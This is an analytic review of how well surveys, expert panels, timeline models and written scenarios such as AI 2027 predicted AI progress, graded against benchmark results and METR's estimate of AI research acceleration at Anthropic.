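Some of the results are less certain than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and two newer models that nobody had tested might have scored higher. Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld result, which raised the respondents' error from 6 points to 13. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result do not measure quite the same thing.

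More than a third of the respondents to each benchmark question also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across all five questions, 81% of these ranges contained the result, from a low of 70% for Cybench to a high of 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Few groups of AI forecasters have judged their own uncertainty this well, though people who give a range may be more careful than the rest.

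### Why Cybench was too low and SWE-bench Verified too high

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts in writing. Many said the tasks looked hard, and they did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because evidence that a model could hack would bring more scrutiny.

The respondents had also started from an outdated figure. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that AI Digest told them the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If the median respondent had expected the same rise in log-odds from 45%, the forecast would have been 71% instead of 62%. The outdated figure may account for nearly half of the 20-point miss.

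On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that reasoning models were well suited to programming and that companies trained their models specifically for this benchmark. Some added that scores usually climb quickly to the ceiling once they pass the middle of the S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that the score stopped at 81%. It doubts that faulty problems were the cause, because it estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty, and models had between them solved 87%.

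OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests a larger share, because the faulty hard problems it found make up about 16% of the full set. If models could solve none of those, the highest possible score would be 84%, and the forecast of 88% could not have come true. Some of the faulty problems must be solvable, because models have between them solved 87% of the set. But to reach the forecast, a single model would have needed to solve more problems than all models combined have solved.

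Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but scored about equally well. The group with later dates did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39). The errors in the table suggest that higher forecasts were more accurate on Cybench and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the same pattern among its own staff, who did especially well on Cybench and worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high.

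People can also hold long timelines without expecting slow benchmark progress if they think high scores are weak evidence that a model can replace a worker. One year of scores cannot settle that disagreement.

### Before and after o3

Three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced o3, with a reported score of 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. This already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. The median forecast before the announcement turned out to be about 30 points too low, and the median after it about 10 points too high. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right because the two groups' errors offset each other.

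Later respondents also started from a misleading figure. The 24% came from OpenAI's internal tests, while o3 scored about 19% in Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI's reviewer made a similar error, writing in May 2025 that scores would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. The reviewer later blamed this partly on reading too much into o3's sudden jump.

The announcement of o3's results also affected the ranking of individual forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered before it and finished 41st of 413 overall, but 8th among the 138 early respondents. Of the 40 people ahead of him, 33 answered after it.

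### OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest also asked about dangerous abilities. Under a framework from 2023, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, and respondents gave the chance that each rating would rise during 2025:

| Risk area | Change | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
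| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The three resolved forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question. Many respondents reasoned that a model was unlikely to help create a truly novel threat, and Epoch AI knows of no case in which one did. But a model could also reach the high level by giving someone with basic training meaningful help towards a weapon, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition. The virology forecasts of 2025 contained a similar error.

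That verdict could have been different. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and the next month Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the weapons question ambiguous. Without that question, the Brier score would be 0.14, so the group's record on dangerous abilities depends mostly on one debatable ruling.

### The 2026 edition

The second survey closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, how much AI speeds up AI research, revenue and public opinion, and its questions resolve on 31 December. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, have been betting on the same questions under nearly the same rules:

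- **Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.** In Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the median is about 174. Adding 15 points a year, the pace since April 2024, to GPT-5's 150 gives about 171.
- **Doubling time of METR's time horizon.** The median in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* is about 3.9 months, with an 18% chance of less than three. The doubling time reported after METR's November update was about 3.6 months.

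Market odds move with the news, so they are a better guide to the likely result than to what people expected in January. Individual forecasts are more useful for that. By March, Cotra, who finished third in the 2025 survey, had abandoned her forecast on one important measure, time horizon, as too low. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she concluded in the summer that this prediction had failed too, though the case was more ambiguous on a closer look.

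### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its panel, LEAP, in June 2025 to survey the same people for three years. The first three monthly surveys drew on 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answered the same questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

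Murphy and colleagues compared respondents with the people they had invited. Members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees. Employees of leading AI companies were underrepresented, making up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences hardly changed the results, so who chose to respond is unlikely to explain the panel's errors.

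For most numerical questions, panelists give a median, the 25th and 75th percentiles, and their reasons. They see a recent value of the quantity and detailed rules for judging the outcome. Those rules can affect a forecast as much as the technology does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only a 2% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. That made the deadline nearly impossible to meet even if an AI found a proof immediately.

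The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first misreported the answers to a question about general progress. The question asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but the report presented the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid even though their own probability of rapid progress was zero. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error. The benchmark questions do not have this problem, because an outside score determines their answers.

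### FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro

In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, panelists learned that the best FrontierMath score in April had been 19%. Their median forecasts were as follows, with the median 25th and 75th percentiles in brackets:

| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% (23–41) | 55% (38–70) | 75% (52–93) |
| Public | 27% (20–35) | 38% (28–50) | 50% (36–65) |

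Superforecasters gave forecasts similar to the experts'. The result for 2025, 40.7%, was just inside the experts' range and outside the public's. The forecasts for later years fared much worse. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, above the level that the median expert had given a 25% chance of exceeding by the end of 2030. 23% of experts had expected a score of at least 90% by then.

The official result could still differ slightly from these scores. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute's rules require testing on the April 2025 version.

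Experts who gave low forecasts argued that the fastest progress was over, or that there was too little good mathematical training data. One mathematician thought advanced mathematics needed a kind of creativity that language models could not acquire. Experts who gave high forecasts pointed to the short history of reasoning models and to the ease of checking mathematical answers, which makes mathematics suitable for reinforcement learning.

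The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the survey wave of November and December 2025. The median expert in that wave forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. Todd, a panelist, had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the averages for experts, superforecasters and the public.

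The hard set had only 15 problems, however, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and the expert forecast of 14% meant about two. A reader of the institute's post noted that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI systems had already solved. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems. With so few problems, either score could easily be 20 points away from the score on a larger set, but both are far above the median forecast for 2026.

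### A forecast nearly overtaken during the survey

From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of the year. The best model until then had reached 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This was above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

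The experts' median implies a doubling every seven months, which matches METR's long-run rate. With a doubling every 4.3 months, METR's rate for the years since 2023, 1.5 hours would grow to 5.8 hours by the end of the year. That is close to Todd's forecast of 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

The panel expected growth to slow further after 2026. The median expert thought a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would mean a doubling time of more than two years. The median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters said 2028, a rare case in which they expected faster progress than the experts.

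METR's November figure of about a working week is for 50% success, so it does not settle these forecasts. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio held in November, the 80% horizon was about eight hours or somewhat less, which fits Todd's range and is probably about twice the panel's medians.

### Two explanations for the slow forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with the results. Of the five panel forecasts he reviewed, three were inside or on course for his stated range, and the other two were much too slow. He says he had expected the faster trend since 2024 to partly fade and had thought about benchmark gains in points instead of log-odds. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

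His FrontierMath forecast of 32% may have been more accurate than he suggests. He dates it to the end of 2026, but the dates in the panel's main question on that benchmark were 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. If his 32% was for the first of those dates, he missed by nine percentage points.

The time-horizon forecasts support his first reason. The experts' median matched the old trend exactly, although evidence for the new trend was public. Cotra hedged in the same way in January 2026, placing her median only slightly above the long-run trend.

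His second reason can be tested on FrontierMath. If log-odds are the right scale, the score should have risen by about the same amount of log-odds each month:

| Date | Best score | Points gained per month | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of December 2024 | 2% | – | – |
| Mid-April 2025 | 19% | 3.8 | 0.54 |
| Mid-August 2025 | 29% | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| End of December 2025 | 40.7% | 2.6 | 0.12 |
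| Mid-September 2026 | 94% | 6.3 | 0.37 |

Progress was uneven on both scales, and more so in log-odds. A straight line drawn in August 2025 from the 2% of December 2024 through the latest score reaches 43% at the end of 2025 in percentage points, close to the actual 40.7%, and 67% in log-odds. For September 2026 the log-odds line does better, giving 98% against 70% in points. The choice of scale mattered a great deal by the end of 2025, when redrawing the line would have given 87% for that month in log-odds and 66% in points.

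Even the trend lines in percentage points rise much faster than the panel expected. The line from August 2025 passes 70% in September 2026, while the median expert forecast 55% for the end of 2027. The experts' forecasts rise 12 points between April and December 2025, then 12 points a year until the end of 2027 and about 7 points a year afterward. The experts expected progress to slow on either scale, so reading the scores in points cannot be the main cause of their error.

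The experts' forecast for 2025 may still be explained by their judging progress in percentage points. The record panelists saw began at about 1% in June 2024. A straight line from there through 19% in April 2025 gives 34% for the end of the year, only slightly above the experts' 31%.

There was another sign in October 2025 that scores could rise quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had together solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once, while the best score by a single model was 29%. A single model that reliably solved all the problems in that 57% would have nearly doubled the best score without any new ability. Epoch AI judged at the time that less than 70% of the problems were within reach of existing models, so the rise to 94% also required better models.

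### Why the survey did better than the panel

AI Digest and LEAP both asked for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, which allows a direct comparison:

| Respondents | Latest score they saw | Months ahead | Median forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest, before o3 | 2% | 12–13 | About 10% | 30 points too low |
| AI Digest, after o3 | 24% | 11–12 | About 50% | 10 points too high |
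| LEAP experts | 19% | 4–6 | 31% | 10 points too low |
| LEAP public | 19% | 4–6 | 27% | 14 points too low |

The experts erred about as much as the AI Digest respondents who had seen o3, and much less than those who had not. AI Digest's nearly perfect median depended on how many people happened to answer before o3 was announced.

The starting data made the largest difference. The two AI Digest groups came from the same audience, but their medians were about 40 points apart. LEAP's experts had a more accurate starting score than the later AI Digest respondents, but that score was already several months old, and a model reached 29% in August. Mayland also notes that panelists do not all work from the same information. He gave weight to a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive about the Millennium problems and suspected others had not seen it.

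Who the respondents were seems to have mattered less. AI Digest's audience followed AI closely and expected fast progress, while LEAP includes many professors and economists. Yet the later AI Digest respondents expected log-odds to rise by about 0.10 a month, and LEAP's experts, counting from April, expected about 0.08. LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. The clearest difference was that the public expected less progress than the experts at every date.

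LEAP's largest errors were on dates after the end of 2025, which AI Digest's first survey did not cover. FrontierMath scores rose by about 0.13 log-odds a month between April and December 2025, and almost three times as fast in 2026. If the later AI Digest respondents had extended their expected pace from the December 2025 score of 40.7%, they would have forecast 62% for September 2026, which is 32 points too low.

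## Timeline models and written scenarios

A timeline model calculates a date from separate estimates, such as how fast computing gets cheaper, whereas surveys and panels ask people directly for a date or a score. A written scenario describes year by year how events might unfold. Both models and scenarios can cover broad abilities that no benchmark measures, and they lay out their assumptions, so readers can later find out which assumptions failed. The most influential model of the early 2020s put human-level AI in the 2050s, largely because of the input its author had studied least. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, seemed too fast until November 2026, when its authors concluded that AI was speeding up AI research earlier than they had predicted.

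### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra published the model in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much compute a developer would need to train an AI as capable as a person, then calculates when a developer could first afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog, explains how the model combines four inputs:

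- **Required compute.** Cotra averaged several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. The central one was the computing capacity of a human brain.
- **Hardware price.** This is the number of operations a dollar buys, which rises every year.
- **Spending.** This is how much a company will pay for its largest training run.
- **Algorithmic progress.** Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* defines this as a fall in the training compute needed for a given level of capability, through better algorithms or better data.

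If growth is steady, the number of years until a developer can train such a system is

$$t=\frac{\log_{10}(R/C_0)}{\log_{10}(s\times h\times a)}$$

Here $R$ is the required compute and $C_0$ is the compute of today's largest training run. The factors $s$, $h$ and $a$ are the yearly growth in spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, and their product is the growth in "effective compute". GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train, roughly twelve orders of magnitude below the requirement. At tenfold growth a year, closing that gap would take twelve years. Cotra's growth rates were lower, and she assumed spending growth would eventually slow, so her dates centred on the 2050s.

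The choice of anchor hardly affects the forecast date, although critics mostly attacked the anchors. One anchor counted the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution, which seemed a strange guide to how much computation a training run would need. But the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain planning over hours or days, gives almost the same date. At tenfold growth a year, even a tenfold error in $R$ moves the date by only one year. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds every year.

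In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of a later version of the model with Epoch AI's measurements, and Astral Codex Ten applies most of the results to Cotra's original:

| Input | Cotra's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Required compute | Average of several anchors | Not yet known |
| Spending | Rapid growth | Close |
| Hardware price | Steady fall | Close |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Added to growth |
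| Algorithmic progress | About 30% a year | About 200% a year |

### What the error in algorithmic progress did

Epoch AI's figures imply that the compute in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, while algorithms became 3 times as efficient. The effect of the algorithmic error alone becomes clear if both calculations use the correct figure for compute:

| Algorithmic progress | Effective compute after 1 year | After 5 years |
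|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 4.7 times | 2,200 times |
| 200% a year | 10.8 times | 147,000 times |

After five years, the slower forecast is too low by a factor of 65. Growth at that rate would take 7.7 years to reach the higher figure, so the forecast is 2.7 years behind. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 18 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image recognition model from 2012, had halved every 16 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered the rate because she thought researchers find it easier to optimise a narrow task with a clear benchmark than to improve a system that nobody has yet built. Measured in logarithms, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, and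 the choice of source accounts for the rest. Later research found that efficiency improves far more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out at the time that the elaborate model could depend on one or two such guesses.

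The 200% figure is also uncertain. It comes from a 2024 paper on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included later stages of training. It estimated that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Catching up may be easier than reaching a level for the first time, so this estimate is not directly comparable with Cotra's input. Ho and colleagues also found faster progress than earlier studies, though their estimate was broadly consistent with those studies.

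Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, although compute remains perhaps the most important resource for research. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than $10^{26}$ operations. That is at most 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, or growth of about 3.2 times a year, slightly less than the 3.6 times a year that Epoch AI measured for the largest runs.

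Most Claude models in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and some of these advanced the frontier, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Other Claude models could have used more compute, and a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong notes that the strongest ones may have.

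Cotra's model also understated the uncertainty in its forecast. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now give as their central estimates. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress. A range from 30% to 200% would have put much more probability on early dates.

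In 2023, Tom Davidson added AI's own contribution to AI research to the model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version, it gave 2030. The model's structure therefore held up better than its original date, although nobody can grade the new date yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected an earlier date because he thought researchers would find a new approach long before the existing one succeeded in the 2050s. Alexander argues that no such change has happened, and that the existing approach advanced faster than Cotra expected.

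### Two essays, from 2021 and 2024

A scenario can make claims that do not come out of a formula. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, in June 2024. Their main checkable claims about AI systems fared as follows:

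| Author | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Companies adapt large models into chatbots in 2022 | Right |
| Kokotajlo | The largest models have about half a trillion parameters in 2023 | A year late, since PaLM had 540 billion in 2022 |
| Kokotajlo | The largest training run up to 2024 takes about $5\times10^{25}$ operations | Close to Epoch AI's estimates |
| Kokotajlo | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025 | Too slow, since Meta's Cicero reached the top 10% of players in 2022 |
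| Kokotajlo | By 2025 developers care more about letting models run longer before answering than about size | Right, and slightly late |
| Aschenbrenner | Models master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two | Right, since OpenAI's o1 outscored experts three months later |
| Aschenbrenner | Chatbots develop into agents that use a computer | Right |
| Aschenbrenner | AI can plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Not yet due |

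Kokotajlo's most impressive forecast was that models would be run for longer, which he made three years before reasoning models appeared. He had a different mechanism in mind, though, in which many copies of a model work together like an office. He wrongly expected that in 2024 growth in chatbot use would slow and excitement would fade. His errors on AI capabilities were mostly underestimates of how fast they would improve, which was unusual for a forecast that readers in 2021 found bold.

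Aschenbrenner based his forecast on training compute and algorithmic efficiency each growing by half an order of magnitude a year, which would increase effective compute tenfold annually. This is close to the 10.7-fold increase that Astral Codex Ten cites from Epoch AI. He also expected further gains from giving models tools and time to think. If training compute had grown at his rate from Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, training runs would have reached roughly $10^{27}$ operations in 2026. Most of that year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that, so at Anthropic, at least, much of the progress came with less training compute than he expected.

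Neither author gave probabilities for most of these claims, so nobody can measure their calibration. The essays also became famous partly because they aged well, which makes them a selective sample.

### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's programming in early 2027. By the end of that year, AI systems doing AI research have developed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The authors included many numbers so that others could check the scenario.

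In February 2026 AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, concluded that reality was moving at about 65% of the forecast pace. The results varied a great deal between subjects:

- **Programming benchmark.** The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best was 74.5%. In log-odds, that is only 16% of the expected rise.
- **Length of coding tasks.** The pace was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the forecast, depending on which version of the forecast one uses.
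- **Help with research.** AI sped up the companies' software research less than forecast, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it was already helping in early 2025.
- **Compute.** Growth was mostly on schedule, though perhaps not for the largest single training run.

The 65% is an average over subjects. The mean of 75% and the median of 84% count every prediction equally, which gives compute more weight. If the seven compute predictions had been exactly on schedule, a mean of 75% would imply that the other eight averaged 53%. The authors preferred the lower figure because they were more unsure about what AI could do with compute than about how much there would be. In July they raised their estimate to about 75%.

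AI 2027's authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. Agents became useful to programmers but remained unreliable elsewhere, and OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their ratings of the biological risk from their models. The scenario overstated the gap between companies, giving its fictional leader, OpenBrain, a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. The authors estimated the real gap between the top American companies at no more than two months.

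One of the scenario's predictions came true after the grading. It described a late-2025 model that was good at hacking because of its training in programming and web browsing. In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills had emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, according to *AI 2027 Update* (2026) by the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch lists many such parallels but admits that it cannot measure how accurate a story is.

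### A mistake in the graph

The two scores for task length differ because of a drawing error in a graph published with the scenario. The graph showed METR's time horizon at 80% success and a curve meant to show the model's forecast, but the curve rose faster than the model's typical path to full coding automation in March 2027. Real progress was a third slower than the drawn curve but 4% faster than the model's actual forecast. The comparison was also updated for METR's revised set of tasks.

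A score of 0.66 is fair for grading the published forecast, because readers saw that curve and could not have known about the correct one. For deciding whether to trust the model's next forecast, 1.04 is more relevant.

Even the corrected curve later became too steep. On that curve, the 80% horizon reached about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. METR's November figure for 50% success, an easier standard, was about one working week. When a curve bends upward, a forecast can match its first year and still be far off in the second, because most of the growth comes late.

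### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as the authors' best guess for when superintelligence would arrive. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

A forecast's most likely year and its median can be years apart when the possible dates stretch far into the future. Suppose a forecaster gives fully automated coding a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 13% in 2029, with the remaining 50% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. If automation doesn't arrive in 2027, someone who treats that year as the median will record an error of at least several months, even though the forecaster gave that outcome an 80% chance.

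The distinction also changes how to read the pace multiplier. The scenario has automated coding arriving 23 months after publication. An author with a median of mid-2028 would have expected it after about 39 months, which is $23/39$, or 59%, of the scenario's pace. For that author, a measured pace of 65% is slightly faster than expected. A pace below 100% shows that progress was slower than in the scenario, but not necessarily slower than its authors expected.

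A scenario also has no ranges, so it cannot be overconfident in the way a forecast can. Grading one as a median leaves out the probabilities of slower and faster futures, which are needed to judge its authors' calibration. They gave those probabilities in separate timeline forecasts, which changed a great deal.

### Forecasts that moved back and forth

FutureSearch contributed to the timeline forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* and was the most cautious of the groups involved. Its median for a superhuman coder, an AI that does any programming task the best engineers at a leading company can do, but faster and more cheaply, was 2032. It expected bottlenecks in research, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. The authors of the scenario moved towards this view during 2025, then away from it:

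| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About 2030 | 2031 |

The columns are only roughly comparable. In these forecasts, Kokotajlo and Lifland predicted an "automated coder", which by their definition exists once the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

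They made these forecasts partly with the AI Futures Model, which extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the level they think an automated coder would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two main reasons for Kokotajlo's shift in April. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he had lowered the required 80% time horizon from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

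A simplified calculation shows the effect of each change. Going from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours to one of three working years takes about 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. The faster doubling time cuts this to 48 months, and the lower requirement cuts it to 42. The real model gives earlier dates because it allows the doubling time to shrink over time.

The authors knew the method was weak, since nobody can say what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduced alternatives based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second method subtracts one from the speed-up, so working at 1.5 times normal speed counts as 0.5, and assumes this number keeps doubling at a steady rate. The forecasts moved slightly earlier, and the authors felt "somewhat more confident" in them.

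### METR's estimate of research speed at Anthropic

Less than three months later, on 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported a result that had been very unlikely under the model. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

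Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) covers an estimate based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

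The statistical range understates the uncertainty because the result also depends on how one analyses the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR thought the gap might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The result also depends heavily on whether unreleased models are considered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos had been a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

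METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so readers who accept it are relying more on METR's judgement than on data they can examine. Anthropic could remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it published a list of the important evidence it had to withhold. It warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

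### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out in three steps that AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress.

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to make up the whole increase. Where algorithms normally supply a share $f$ of the growth, they must improve $1+1/f$ times as fast. A share of one half gives 3, and two-thirds gives 2.5, which matches the range Cotra suggests.
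2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. **Allowing for harder ideas.** Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the required labour keeps rising. Cotra's rough guess for October is 10 times.

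Anthropic's staff had estimated the speed-up at about 12 times in informal Slack polls, so the two figures seem to agree. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such a large speed-up implausible. He calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, and the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for the researchers and 1.1 times for overall progress. His comparison probably understates the total effect of AI, since GPT-5.2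 was already helping the researchers.

Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR did not rule out extra compute for experiments as a cause. According to a model he cites, using twice as much as usual would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a third of the acceleration METR measured. Anthropic would have good reason to give more experimental compute to researchers who had become more productive, so AI's direct share of the acceleration could well be lower than 80%.

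### A surprise the model put below 4%

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's findings into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. Taking 80% of a 90% increase reproduces this figure, since it gives 72%. Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. A 4% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.92 and a logarithmic score of 3.2.

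One surprise does not prove that the model was overconfident, but this one is more serious because it came less than three months after the forecast. Progress could hardly have changed much in that time, so the forecasters must have underestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the November assessment, METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. The AI Futures Model allowed a wide range of dates for future milestones but too narrow a range for the speedup at the time of the forecast, which outsiders could not observe directly.

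The size of the miss depends on METR's estimate, however. METR said it would not be surprised by a lower figure of 1.3 times for the true acceleration. If that figure is right and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, then AI's contribution was only 1.24 times. That would fall within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster surprised by METR's findings, had expected for the year.

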